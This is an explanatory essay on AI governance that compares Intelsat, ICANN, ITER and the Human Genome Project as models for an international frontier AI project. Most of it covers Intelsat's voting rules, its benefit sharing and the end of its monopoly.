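# Intelsat, ICANN, ITER and the Human Genome Race as Models for Jointly Developed AI

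## Why compare jointly developed AI with satellites, domain names, fusion and the genome?

A joint AI project is an effort to build frontier AI that several governments sponsor and oversee, with or without private firms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies lead the field today, and no group of governments has yet produced a competitive model. But governments have pooled money and authority for other new technologies, and people who design joint AI projects study those ventures for rules to copy and mistakes to avoid. Four varied examples are the satellite organisation Intelsat, the internet naming body ICANN, the fusion reactor ITER, and the public effort to read the human genome, which raced a company named Celera.

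Jointly developed AI has recently moved beyond policy papers. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a French presidency statement of 2 December, describes a laboratory that seven European states and the European Commission are setting up with public computing capacity and private investment. The laboratory starts with more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Shared inspection of models that others build has wider support. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

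### Why some people want one

The most obvious reason is money. CFG, a Brussels think tank, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. For a middle-sized country, sharing the cost may be the only way to take part. This argument is less persuasive for the strongest state. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that cost-sharing would matter more to American leaders if they expected AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet than if they expected something far bigger, because they would then accept much larger costs to get it.

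The safety argument for joint development is that it would give developers more time to test their models. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, notes that several companies have similar capabilities and compete hard, so any company that stops to test its models properly risks losing its place. He would merge their efforts into one civilian project with a long lead, which would allow it to slow down. He adds that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one project at present, and it may not be the one with the most dangerous model.

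The argument for a joint project depends on it having a real lead over its competitors. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project, because a slow one could fall behind and lose the breathing room that justified it. Brundage concedes that the idea has a low "policy readiness level", meaning nobody has worked out in enough detail how it would suit the companies and states that would have to join.

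Other arguments concern who holds the technology. Brundage argues that because advanced AI exposes everyone to risk, everyone has a moral claim to share in the benefits and to hold the developers to account. Forethought worries more about domination by whoever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Such a system could also do AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that, if this process ran far enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. On this view, a coalition looks safer than a single state because each member fears the others and will demand checks on them.

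But a joint project also puts a great deal of power in one place. Forethought sees concentration of power and weaker innovation as disadvantages of a joint project compared with well-regulated private companies, and it supports the joint approach only tentatively. Whether a joint AI project reduces the danger of domination or only moves it depends on the project's internal rules, so the record of earlier joint bodies matters.

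### How developers make a frontier model, and why others can copy it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. Developers often count it in operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

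Engineers first design a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense. During training, a computer runs the network on a passage of text and compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word. It works out which small change to each weight would have brought the prediction closer, makes those changes and moves on to the next passage. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts, which turns a text predictor into a system that can hold a conversation or write software.

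All this spending produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Brundage describes weights as "just a list of numbers" and concludes that keeping them secure means keeping them secret, though he wants the project around them to work as openly as it can.

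AI chips are much easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models. Sastry and colleagues point out that people can easily share the other three, whereas chips are physical objects from a supply chain that a few firms dominate. Sellers can refuse to ship chips, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. A joint AI project could therefore have fairly good control over who trains new models, but rather poor control over who keeps copies of existing ones.

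### The four ventures

Intelsat built and ran the first global system of communications satellites, which carried telephone calls and television between continents. It began in 1964 with eleven countries, according to ITSO, the treaty body that survives from it. The treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a share of ownership equal to its share of the costs, and put the initial cost at $200 million. The largest owner was COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created in 1962 to represent the United States.

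The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has coordinated the top level of the internet's naming system since 1998. This system lets a computer turn a name such as example.org into a numerical address. Engineers, governments, user groups and companies that operate domain names take part in making ICANN's policies. Most of its money comes from fees from the domain-name industry.

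ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, intended to show that fusing light atoms can yield more heat than the fuel takes in. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed its founding treaty in 2006 and are still building it. The EU covers a little under half the cost and the other six about 9 per cent each, mostly by supplying manufactured parts and services instead of cash.

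The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China did the work, and most of the money came from the American government and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. In 1998 Celera Genomics, a privately funded American company, announced that it would sequence the genome faster and sell access to its database.

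| Venture | Legal form | What it produced | What someone leaving could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Treaty, plus a commercial agreement among telecoms operators | Satellite links, for a fee | Technical knowledge, but no satellites |
| ICANN | Californian non-profit corporation, no founding treaty | Coordination; it builds nothing | A copy of the directory, but not the world's habit of using it |
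| ITER | Treaty | Experimental results, so far mostly engineering | Know-how and factories at home, but no reactor |
| Genome project | Consortium of funders and laboratories, no treaty | A public DNA sequence | Everything, since publication was the aim |

Intelsat was a commercial utility operating under a treaty, and ITER is a treaty-based experiment. ICANN is a private non-profit that coordinates machines owned by others. In the genome case, a public consortium raced a company.

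None of these matches a joint AI project very well, but the differences are useful. A joint AI project would sell something businesses want, as Intelsat did, and would need costly equipment at a few sites, as ITER does. Its product would be as easy to copy as the genome sequence, but its members would have strong reasons to keep it secret. ICANN makes no product to steal, and anyone may download the small file at the top of the naming system. Its influence depends on network operators everywhere continuing to consult the same version of that file. A joint AI project would also need outsiders to keep accepting its authority after they had gained the means to ignore it.

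Writers on joint AI projects more often compare them to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that both fit less well than Intelsat, because AGI is a general-purpose technology that people would probably use mainly for commerce, whereas CERN was created for science and the Manhattan Project for war.

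### Benefit allocation, defection and capture

Benefit allocation means the rules for which participants get the money, contracts, technology and use of the product. At ITER, for example, a member that pays 9 per cent of the cost has access to all the scientific results. Governments rarely join such ventures purely out of enthusiasm for the technology, and the benefits they expect tend to shape the design from the first negotiations.

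Defection means that a participant breaks the rules, withholds its share, builds a rival or leaves. The United States, for example, left the ITER design effort in the late 1990s and came back in 2003. Celera stretches the definition because it never belonged to the public genome consortium. It is included because the consortium faced the same problem that a breakaway member would pose for a joint AI project, a capable competitor that used much the same methods but had none of the same obligations.

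Capture means that one state or firm makes a shared body serve its own ends. COMSAT had the opportunity to capture Intelsat because it was both the largest owner and the manager, so it recommended the big contracts and also cast the most votes on them. Pelton, who worked for COMSAT in the 1960s, describes both roles in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (2025). This dominance does not by itself amount to capture, since the other members knew how large the American share was when they signed the treaty. Showing capture would require evidence of decisions that served COMSAT or Washington but harmed the other members.

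A rule can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, sharing technology widely gives members a reason to join, but it also makes them more able to leave. A dominant member can keep a project together through a difficult decade, but its partners may then be unable to overrule it.

### What the past can and cannot show

Four hand-picked ventures are not a representative sample of joint projects. People remember Intelsat and ITER because governments created them. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, failed in negotiation with the Soviet Union and left no institution to study. Counting outcomes among the famous projects therefore cannot establish how often joint projects succeed, or that they usually fail.

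A single case also makes it hard to tell causes apart. Intelsat's members reached agreement in two years, perhaps because the interim treaty postponed the hardest questions, or perhaps because the United States led in technology. Forethought reports that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but saw that their technology was not good enough. Both explanations fit the facts, but they lead to opposite advice for anyone designing a joint AI project among states that could each build their own system.

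Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept that several countries can build a commercially and strategically valuable technology together, and that both the leading state and its allies can benefit. One case can show that this is possible, but it is harder to tell how far the lesson applies to AI. Armed forces ran their own satellite systems, so Intelsat's members could share the commercial system without sharing their most sensitive equipment. Frontier models cannot be separated as cleanly, because the same weights may serve both an accountant and a weapons designer. Forethought recognises this difference but thinks a project with limited membership could still work. Allies also have more bargaining power than they did in the 1960s, which could slow negotiations. The United States needed little foreign technology then, but it now relies on a Taiwanese firm to make advanced chips and a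 Dutch firm for the machines that print them.

Survival is also a poor measure of success. Intelsat's 1964 agreement aimed for a single global satellite system. Its satellites passed to a private company in 2001, and the treaty body continued as ITSO to make sure the company kept its promises of worldwide service. By ITSO's account, it took the company to arbitration over funding in 2019, and the company filed for bankruptcy the next year. In 2022 the member states voted unanimously to keep ITSO going. The Human Genome Project, by contrast, closed in 2003 because it had finished the sequence.

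## How did Intelsat give the United States control and its partners a say?

American planners preparing for talks with European governments in February 1964 wrote that no other country had developed and launched a communications satellite, and they expected Europe to need many years to put up a competing system. They still listed foreign participation among American aims, in a position paper that appears in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*. The United States had committed to a shared system well before then, and Forethought finds no substantial foreign pressure behind that decision.

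### Why the United States shared its lead

The American plan for a global satellite network came out of the space race. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first man in April 1961. Two days after the second launch, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. Vice-President Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network, and Kennedy put both to Congress in May. The United States already led in satellite communications, so the network could bring a victory sooner than the moon landing. William Gilbert Carter, then the State Department's only full-time official for space communications, later attributed the urgency to rivalry with the Soviet Union (Seavey 1985, *Interview with William Gilbert Carter*). He recalled that the idea was to do something that "gets us some credit around the world".

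A network that one superpower owned outright would have earned less of that credit. It would also have been hard to run, because a satellite call needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the land at the far end.

Poorer countries were a large part of the plan. According to Forethought, American officials wanted to reach them before the Soviet Union did and to loosen their ties to the former colonial powers. Carter recalled that calls between north and south passed through London or Paris, and he believed the European telephone administrations wanted to keep this arrangement for the revenue, commercial intelligence and political influence it gave them.

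The most likely alternative to a government-backed system was one owned by AT&T, which carried almost all overseas calls from the United States. In 1960 AT&T told the US Federal Communications Commission that it planned a global satellite network. It favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky. A ground station therefore needs one antenna to follow the satellite in use, another to pick up the next one as it rises, and preferably a spare. Carter thought no developing country had enough telephone traffic to justify the expense. He called AT&T's design a "cable in the sky", suited only to busy routes such as the North Atlantic.

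A geostationary satellite, by contrast, circles the Earth once a day at about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so it appears to stand still from the ground and a station can point a single antenna at it. Three such satellites can cover nearly all the inhabited world. But because they are so far away, a voice takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and down, and AT&T's engineers persuaded most European telephone administrations that callers would not put up with the delay.

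Forethought also says the American military preferred geostationary satellites because they would work with simple, portable ground stations. Documents in the State Department's collection suggest otherwise, at least for 1964. The Defense Department itself planned a medium-altitude system, and Chet Holifield, who chaired a House subcommittee on military operations, warned President Johnson that a geostationary commercial system would not meet military specifications. Military needs therefore seem a weak explanation for the orbit Intelsat eventually used.

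### A private company as the national member

Officials disagreed about who should own the American part of the system. The State Department wanted public ownership because it thought this would look better abroad, and the Justice Department wanted it as a guard against monopoly. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it feared that legislation would take longer. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 created COMSAT (the Communications Satellite Corporation), which was privately owned but subject to some public influence. Telephone and telegraph companies took half the shares and the public took the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the President appointed three more directors.

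COMSAT (1978) dates the company's founding to 1 February 1963. In June 1964 the company raised $200 million by selling shares. Leonard Jaffe, who managed NASA's communications satellite programme, told the COMSAT History Project, a set of interviews from the 1980s, that the founders set the company's capital on the assumption that it would need 40 or 50 low-altitude satellites. The money raised matched the 1964 treaty's estimate for the whole first system, so COMSAT could have paid for everything, which gave the United States a strong position. Carter remembered this as deliberate, because the United States did not want to depend on anyone else's money.

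COMSAT's relations with its own government were less clear. Senate opponents filibustered the 1962 bill, partly because they feared that a private company would end up making foreign policy. Carter and Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, worked out an answer that Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave in testimony. COMSAT would handle commercial and technical negotiations, but the President, acting through the Secretary of State, would decide when a question was political enough for the government to take over.

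That arrangement extended to COMSAT's votes in Intelsat. In a declassified memo held by the National Archives, an official recommended that "Comsat be instructed to vote against" a proposal concerning a European regional satellite. This was only a recommendation, but the official plainly assumed that Washington could direct the company's vote. COMSAT thus answered to shareholders who wanted a profit and to a government with diplomatic aims. As manager of the system, it also answered to a committee of foreign telephone administrations, which had to approve its management fee.

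### What the partners won before the first vote

When Congress passed the Act, nobody in Washington had worked out what an international organisation would look like. Carter said "there really was no plan at all". Britain and Canada asked for talks within weeks, and the three governments met at the end of October 1962. Some State Department officials favoured a forum like the United Nations, with one vote per country. Carter and his colleagues in the department's economic bureau thought such a body would become a debating society.

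COMSAT's first chairman, Philip Graham, preferred to deal with each country separately, as telephone companies had always done. This would have given the United States an advantage because it had the technology, so the Europeans formed a conference of 22 governments. When COMSAT was still pressing for separate talks in March 1964, the conference replied, in a letter from Ambassador Ortona, that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". The Americans agreed to joint talks but insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia, which Forethought describes as a counterweight to the European bloc.

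The partners also resisted a plan to put military circuits on the commercial satellites. The Pentagon and COMSAT were negotiating it in early 1964, and up to half the capacity would have gone to the American government. A British official said that the European conference considered this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join on such terms. One of President Johnson's advisers warned him that the plan made American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The armed forces ended up with their own satellites. Intelsat did not yet exist, so the Europeans had no votes in it, but they could refuse to join, which would have undermined Washington's purpose for the project.

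They had less success on voting power. Intelsat weighted its members' votes, and the negotiators set the weights from forecasts of international telephone traffic. Domestic calls also counted if they went further than two thousand kilometres, so calls between the mainland and Hawaii, Guam or Puerto Rico raised the American share. When Soviet delegates met the Americans in Geneva in June 1964, they objected that the formula ignored television and gave the United States a majority. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first.

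European governments had their own reason to accept weighted voting. Slotten (2015), in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*, observes that it also favoured Western Europe over most of the world, and that Britain looked to the International Monetary Fund as a model. European governments were therefore choosing between a minority share in a group of rich countries and an equal vote in an assembly where they would be outnumbered.

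The partners accepted American control in return for a promise that it would be temporary. The 1964 treaty was an interim agreement, to be renegotiated and replaced by a permanent one. The American position paper from February said that American bargaining power might be at its peak in the early years, and predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim one.

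### The 1964 voting rules, with numbers

Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Forethought gives the American quota as 60.1 per cent, but the treaty's annex, in the text the UK Foreign Office published, has 61.0 per cent. The annex's nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100 with the higher figure. The difference matters because a later reduction that left a starting share of 61.0 per cent just above half would have taken 60.1 per cent just below it.

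The next largest members were far behind, with Britain at 8.4 per cent, France and West Germany at 6.1 each, and Canada at 3.75. A member needed 1.5 per cent to have its own seat on the governing committee, so smaller members had to combine their shares to get one.

The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. Failing that, a majority of votes cast decided ordinary questions, so COMSAT could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required a supermajority, including the type of satellite, the main budget categories, the charges, large contracts, launches, the terms for new members and COMSAT's own fee. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points, which in practice required the support of the United States and of other members with at least 12.5 points between them.

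After 60 days without a decision, approval of some of these matters required only the United States plus 8.5 votes from its partners, instead of 12.5. The lower threshold applied to choosing the satellite for basic global coverage, and to the budgets, contracts and launches for that system and for the experimental satellite before it. Later improvements always required the full 12.5.

As new members joined, the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion, but newcomers could take no more than 17 per cent in total. This produces the following votes at the two extremes.

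| | August 1964 | Newcomers at the 17% limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Western Europe | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Needed for an important decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Needed after 60 days, on some matters | 69.5 | 59.1 |

The United States had a veto throughout. In 1964 the other founders had 39 votes between them, far short of the 73.5 needed to pass any important decision.

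Western Europe had a veto at first, but only if it stuck together. If all of Europe opposed a decision, the Americans could gather their own 61 votes and 8.5 from Canada, Japan and Australia, which left them four short of the 73.5 they needed. Europe could still block the decision without Italy's 2.2 votes, but not without Britain, France or West Germany. After 60 days the threshold on some matters fell to exactly 69.5, so even a united Europe needed one of the other three to block a decision. The thresholds fit these blocs so exactly that the negotiators must have had them in mind.

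Dilution weakened Europe's position. The extra 12.5 points needed for important decisions stayed fixed, while the founders' votes shrank as others joined. If the newcomers, Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the United States, Europe lost its veto once the newcomers held about 4.4 per cent. At the 17 per cent limit, the United States and the newcomers together had 67.6 votes, enough to pass an important decision against all eighteen other founders. Canada, Japan and Australia also lost their special position, because their combined votes, 7.1 at the limit, no longer reached the 8.5 that the United States needed after 60 days.

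Europe could slow this down while its veto lasted, because newcomers' quotas and financial terms were important decisions. The newcomers could also vote against the United States, and with Europe they could have blocked any important decision. But by 1972 the American share of Intelsat's capital had fallen to about 52 per cent, close to the floor, so Europe must have lost its independent veto well before the interim period ended.

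Two other rules protected the smaller partners. No member had to pay towards costs above the original $200 million, though a member that declined would have its quota reduced if others paid instead. If the extra money would take the total above $300 million, the members had to hold a special conference before the committee could decide.

Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This is poor evidence that the partners had much influence, because the members may have mostly agreed, or the minority may have seen no point in forcing a vote it would lose.

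### The permanent agreements

The interim treaty obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements and set 1 January 1970 as the target for bringing them into force. The first conference met in February 1969. An American negotiator told the COMSAT History Project that the central issue was whether and how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia, two of the countries the Americans had brought in to balance Europe, offered the compromise that broke the impasse in 1970. The new treaty opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973.

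The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981) set up an Assembly of Parties for the governments and a Meeting of Signatories for the bodies that invested, such as COMSAT and the national telephone administrations. Every member had one vote in each, and decisions on important questions needed two-thirds of those present and voting. (Forethought mistakenly describes voting in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted.) These equal votes carried limited power. The Assembly could amend the treaty and confirm the choice of chief executive, but on general policy it could mostly only make recommendations. The Meeting of Signatories set general rules on charges and on access to the satellites. Neither could interfere with the powers of the Board of Governors, which ran the system.

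The Board had about twenty governors for the larger investors, or for groups that pooled their shares, and up to five more for regional groups of at least five members, however small their investment. Votes were still weighted, but a member's share now followed its use of the satellites, so the American share would fall automatically as other countries made more calls. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The rest of the Board divided any excess equally, which helped small investors most relative to their size.

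A substantive decision could pass by either of two routes if the governors could not agree unanimously:

- at least four governors voted for it, with two-thirds of all the votes between them; or
- all the governors except three voted for it, whatever their shares.

At the 40 per cent cap on a Board of 25, the United States would have needed at least three other governors with 26.7 per cent of the votes to pass a decision, more than twice the share it had needed from others in 1964. It could still have kept the others from reaching two-thirds, since they would have had only 60 per cent. But the second route allowed 22 governors to overrule it, so it would have needed three allies to be certain of blocking a decision. The two-thirds rule also kept a simple majority of small investors from outvoting the largest ones. If American use ever fell below a third of the total, the United States would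 lose its block on the first route as well.

COMSAT gave up management in stages. It became a contractor for six years. At first, a secretary-general handled legal and administrative work but had no power to supervise COMSAT. By the end of 1976, a director-general, whom the Board chose and the Assembly confirmed, was to take over as Intelsat's chief executive and oversee COMSAT until its contract ended in February 1979.

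### Was it a good bargain?

The United States could have refused to sign the permanent treaty, and the interim one, which had no expiry date, would have stayed in force. The permanent treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, together holding two-thirds of the quotas, which was impossible without COMSAT. The promise to renegotiate therefore depended on Washington's willingness to keep it. Washington did keep it, about three years late, and gave up both its majority and its sole veto.

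Forethought explains this as a trade in which the United States gave up later influence for early control. American officials thought the important decisions, above all the choice of satellite, would come early, and they cared less about what followed. All sides also expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the United States preferred to have more power early and its partners preferred to have more later. Forethought accepts that a country expecting its lead in AI to grow might be less willing to make such a trade.

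The early choices lasted. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into geostationary orbit in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969, two years after the treaty's target. The 1971 agreement kept the aim of global coverage and required Intelsat to charge every user the same rate for the same service, so a poor country on a quiet route paid as much as a rich one.

It is harder to say how much of this the United States owed to its votes. COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before the 1964 treaty existed, and the treaty exempted such contracts from the committee's procurement rules. The lower voting threshold after 60 days gave the Americans a way round European objections to a geostationary global system, but Jaffe also remembered that system as the neater and cheaper option if engineers could make it work. A successful Early Bird would have answered AT&T's complaint about the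 delay.

Historians have tended to see politics and engineering as working together. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributes the organisation's shape to their interplay. Wasserman (1979), in *Satellite communications*, goes further and argues that governments and companies settled the form of the technology itself through conflict and negotiation, as each tried to impose its own requirements. Carter's account supports Wasserman on one point, since he recalls the State Department pushing for an orbit that poorer countries could afford while AT&T and several European administrations wanted the other. But Carter was describing his own achievements more than twenty years later, and he conceded that he might be flattering himself.

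The partners spent more than eight years as junior owners before gaining a real share of control. They had no better offer. They had strengthened their position by negotiating as a bloc and securing the renegotiation in writing, including a guarantee that every party would have a part in setting general policy. The treaty did not specify how large that part would be, and the partners did not find out until 1971.

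## Who profited from Intelsat, and why did its monopoly end?

The 1971 agreements that cut American voting power also made Intelsat work much like a cooperative of telephone companies. According to the copy published by the Maltese government, each member's investment share had to equal its share of the members' total use of the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05 per cent for members that used them little or not at all. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March from the charges of the previous six months. Members contributed capital, and received repayments and a return, in proportion to their shares.

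Everyone who used the satellites paid for them, including users that had invested nothing. Revenue went first to running costs and a cash reserve, then to repaying the members' capital, then to anything Intelsat owed to members that had left, and last to the return on capital. Investors therefore took the loss when revenue fell short. The governing board had to keep the return close to the world cost of borrowing, with an allowance for risk, so Intelsat could not charge monopoly prices.

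### A worked example

Suppose three members have $100 million invested in a satellite system. In one year the system collects $50 million in charges, including $10 million from an outside user. It spends $20 million on running costs, repays $20 million of capital and pays a 10 per cent return.

| $ million | Charges paid | Investment share | Capital repaid | Return | Charges minus receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
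| Member A | 24 | 60% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Member B | 12 | 30% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Member C | 4 | 10% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside user | 10 | none | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 100% | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Most of A's return comes from the charges A itself pays. A would therefore gain little from a higher rate of return, because its charges would rise to fund it. As a group, the members gain only the $2 million of return included in the outsider's charges. A member could do better by investing more than its use required, which the rules allowed when another member's use had grown and that member did not want to invest more.

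When the shares changed, members whose shares rose paid those whose shares fell, based on the original cost of the equipment minus depreciation. In the example, the system is worth $80 million after the first year's repayment. If A's share then fell to 50 per cent and C's rose to 20, C would pay A $8 million. New members bought in at the same valuation. The founders therefore earned something like interest on their early risk but gave up any capital gain. They would give up much more if the asset were a successful AI model.

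### The telephone monopolies and their customers

The bigger profits came from reselling the circuits to the public. According to Pelton, Intelsat charged its members $64,000 a year for a voice circuit at the start, $32,000 once its third generation of satellites was working and about $10,000 by the early 1980s. After inflation, the charge fell by more than 90 per cent.

Callers benefited much less. Most members were national telephone monopolies, and Pelton, who had moved from COMSAT to Intelsat's management, recalls that they had little reason to pass the savings on. They used the money to subsidise other services, and many developing countries kept international rates high because the calls brought in hard currency. *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson, 1985) also describes the markups on calls as enormous, especially in developing countries. Those countries' telephone administrations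 therefore gained from both cheap satellite access and expensive calls.

### One price for every route

Because Intelsat charged uniform rates, busy routes subsidised quiet ones. A satellite costs about the same to build and launch whether it is full or nearly empty, so a circuit on a busy route costs less to provide.

Two hypothetical satellites each cost $20 million a year. One carries 4,000 circuits over the Atlantic, at $5,000 each, and the other carries 1,000 over the Indian Ocean, at $20,000 each. A uniform price of $8,000 per circuit covers both. Atlantic users then pay $3,000 per circuit above cost and Indian Ocean users pay $12,000 below cost, so the Atlantic route subsidizes the Indian Ocean route by $12 million a year.

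A rival that served only the Atlantic could charge $6,000 and still make money. If it took half the Atlantic circuits, Intelsat would have to raise its uniform price to about $13,300, which would drive away more customers. Real losses would have been smaller, but Intelsat's consultants still predicted in the 1980s that its costs per user would rise by 15 to 36 per cent if it lost its monopoly. A competitor would naturally start in the Atlantic region, which had about two-thirds of Intelsat's circuits.

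By Intelsat's count, about sixty countries benefited from the averaging. Critics replied, according to Cowhey and Aronson, that many of the countries with little traffic were not poor. Averaging also affected only the satellite part of the bill. Intelsat and one of its challengers both estimated that large ground stations and local telephone connections made up 90 per cent of the cost of a transatlantic call. Those large stations were necessary because Intelsat preferred low-power satellites. Small users in developing countries might have gained more from a powerful satellite and a cheap dish than from a subsidised circuit.

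### Who built the satellites

European governments wanted Intelsat to help their industries catch up. Under the interim rules, members could expect contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their firms matched the competition on price and quality. Few European firms could. Hughes Aircraft built the first, second and fourth generations of satellites, TRW built the third, and Ford Aerospace built the fifth. All three were American, and American industry benefited from research that NASA and the armed forces had paid for. By 1972 Americans supplied only about half of Intelsat's capital, yet Intelsat spent 92 per cent of its money in the United States.

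American needs also influenced what Intelsat bought. Pelton describes a quarrel over the second generation of satellites. NASA offered to pay for an improved version of Early Bird that could connect its tracking ships during manned space flights. Switzerland's representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that countries such as his could use. The committee's chairman, a COMSAT vice-president and Pelton's boss, persuaded the members to build NASA's satellite first.

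European complaints brought some changes. COMSAT had kept much of the research for its own laboratories, but under pressure from other members the share going to outside contractors rose from 13 per cent in 1968 to 50 per cent in 1972. The 1971 agreements required open international tenders and board approval for any contract above $500,000. Intelsat had to choose the bid with the best combination of quality, price and delivery time, and between equal bids, the one that would encourage worldwide competition. The rules did not guarantee European firms a share of the work. These firms later won contracts for ground stations and satellite components, but American companies remained the main builders through the 1980s.

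Technical information spread more widely than contracts. A contractor kept ownership of anything it invented for Intelsat but had to disclose it. Members and their companies could use the invention free of charge for Intelsat's satellites and ground stations, and for other purposes on fair and reasonable terms. A French manufacturer could therefore learn from Hughes's inventions but would have to pay to use them in a rival satellite. Forethought notes that American arms-export rules still restricted the sharing of technology that came from military systems.

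### Symphonie and the need for a rocket

The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, partly because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic. Algeria, an Intelsat member, later linked to Intersputnik with Intelsat's approval, so a country could use both.

France and West Germany posed a more serious challenge from inside. On 6 June 1967 they agreed to develop a communications satellite called Symphonie, according to ESA's timeline of European space history. Badenoch writes in *The unfinished Symphonie* that its designers first meant it to compete with Intelsat. But the partners had no reliable way to launch it. Since 1965 American policy had been to refuse help that would significantly encourage separate communications satellites. When the partners asked NASA for a launch in 1968, it agreed only on the understanding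 that the project was experimental. They took this as a refusal to launch an operational system and turned to a European rocket, Europa II. It failed in November 1971, and European governments cancelled it in 1973.

NASA launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975, under a contract that allowed experimental and humanitarian use but no commercial service. Badenoch concludes that this condition ended hopes for a competitor to Intelsat.

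Symphonie's treatment helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. The contract cannot have influenced them, because it dates from June 1974 and they approved Ariane in July 1973. The 1968 reply and a long dispute over later satellites are more likely influences. France also wanted independence from the United States for reasons well beyond telecommunications, while Britain thought it cheaper to buy American launches.

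### Article XIV and its missing penalty

The dispute over later satellites was about Article XIV of the 1971 treaty, which Intelsat's members were then negotiating. The article required members to consult Intelsat before setting up or using a separate system, unless the system was military. For domestic or specialised services, Intelsat considered only whether the satellites would interfere with its own. For international public services, such as ordinary telephone calls, it also considered whether the new system would cause it "significant economic harm".

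Intelsat could only make a recommendation on a member's plan for a separate satellite system, and it could not punish a member that ignored its advice. The United States had wanted binding decisions and failed to get them, but it could still decide whether to launch a satellite. In October 1970 the State Department's Alexis Johnson offered to launch European satellites unless Intelsat found against them. That finding required a two-thirds majority, so if all 77 members voted, opponents would have needed 52 votes to stop a European system. In February 1971, after pressure from COMSAT and American aerospace companies, Johnson instead required Intelsat to approve the system, which meant Europe would need the 52 votes.

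Control of the rockets thus gave a voluntary rule some force, but only until Ariane first flew in 1979. The rule was also easy to satisfy. By 1985 Intelsat had approved five separate arrangements:

- Eutelsat's European satellites
- Arabsat, for Arab countries
- Indonesia's Palapa-B, which also served neighbouring countries
- Algeria's link to Intersputnik
- the use of American domestic satellites for Canada and Bermuda.

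Cowhey and Aronson explain that Eutelsat passed the test of economic harm because the European telephone administrations declared that they would not use satellites unless they could have their own. Intelsat could therefore hardly claim that it would lose their traffic. Even Intelsat's consultants admitted that the test's criteria were muddled. Consultation did have some effect on weaker members, since Intelsat discouraged Indonesia from using Palapa-B for a regional news service.

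### How Washington broke the single system

The decisive challenge to Intelsat's monopoly came from the United States, the country that had created it. In March 1983 Orion, a small company with no satellites and no known customers, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch a transatlantic service. Orion wanted to sell capacity to large firms for their internal calls and data, and argued that this was a new market that Intelsat did not serve. Four other companies soon applied as well.

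Intelsat replied that private networks would end up carrying public calls. A bank's New York switchboard could take a call from Europe over a private satellite and pass it to a customer through the local telephone network, and regulators could not easily detect this. Intelsat's members voted unanimously against Orion in October 1983. But the Reagan administration was opening domestic telecommunications to competition, and Congress was pressing for the same abroad. The United States also had little control over Intelsat left to lose, because COMSAT's stake had shrunk to 23 per cent, less than the third it would have needed to block most board decisions.

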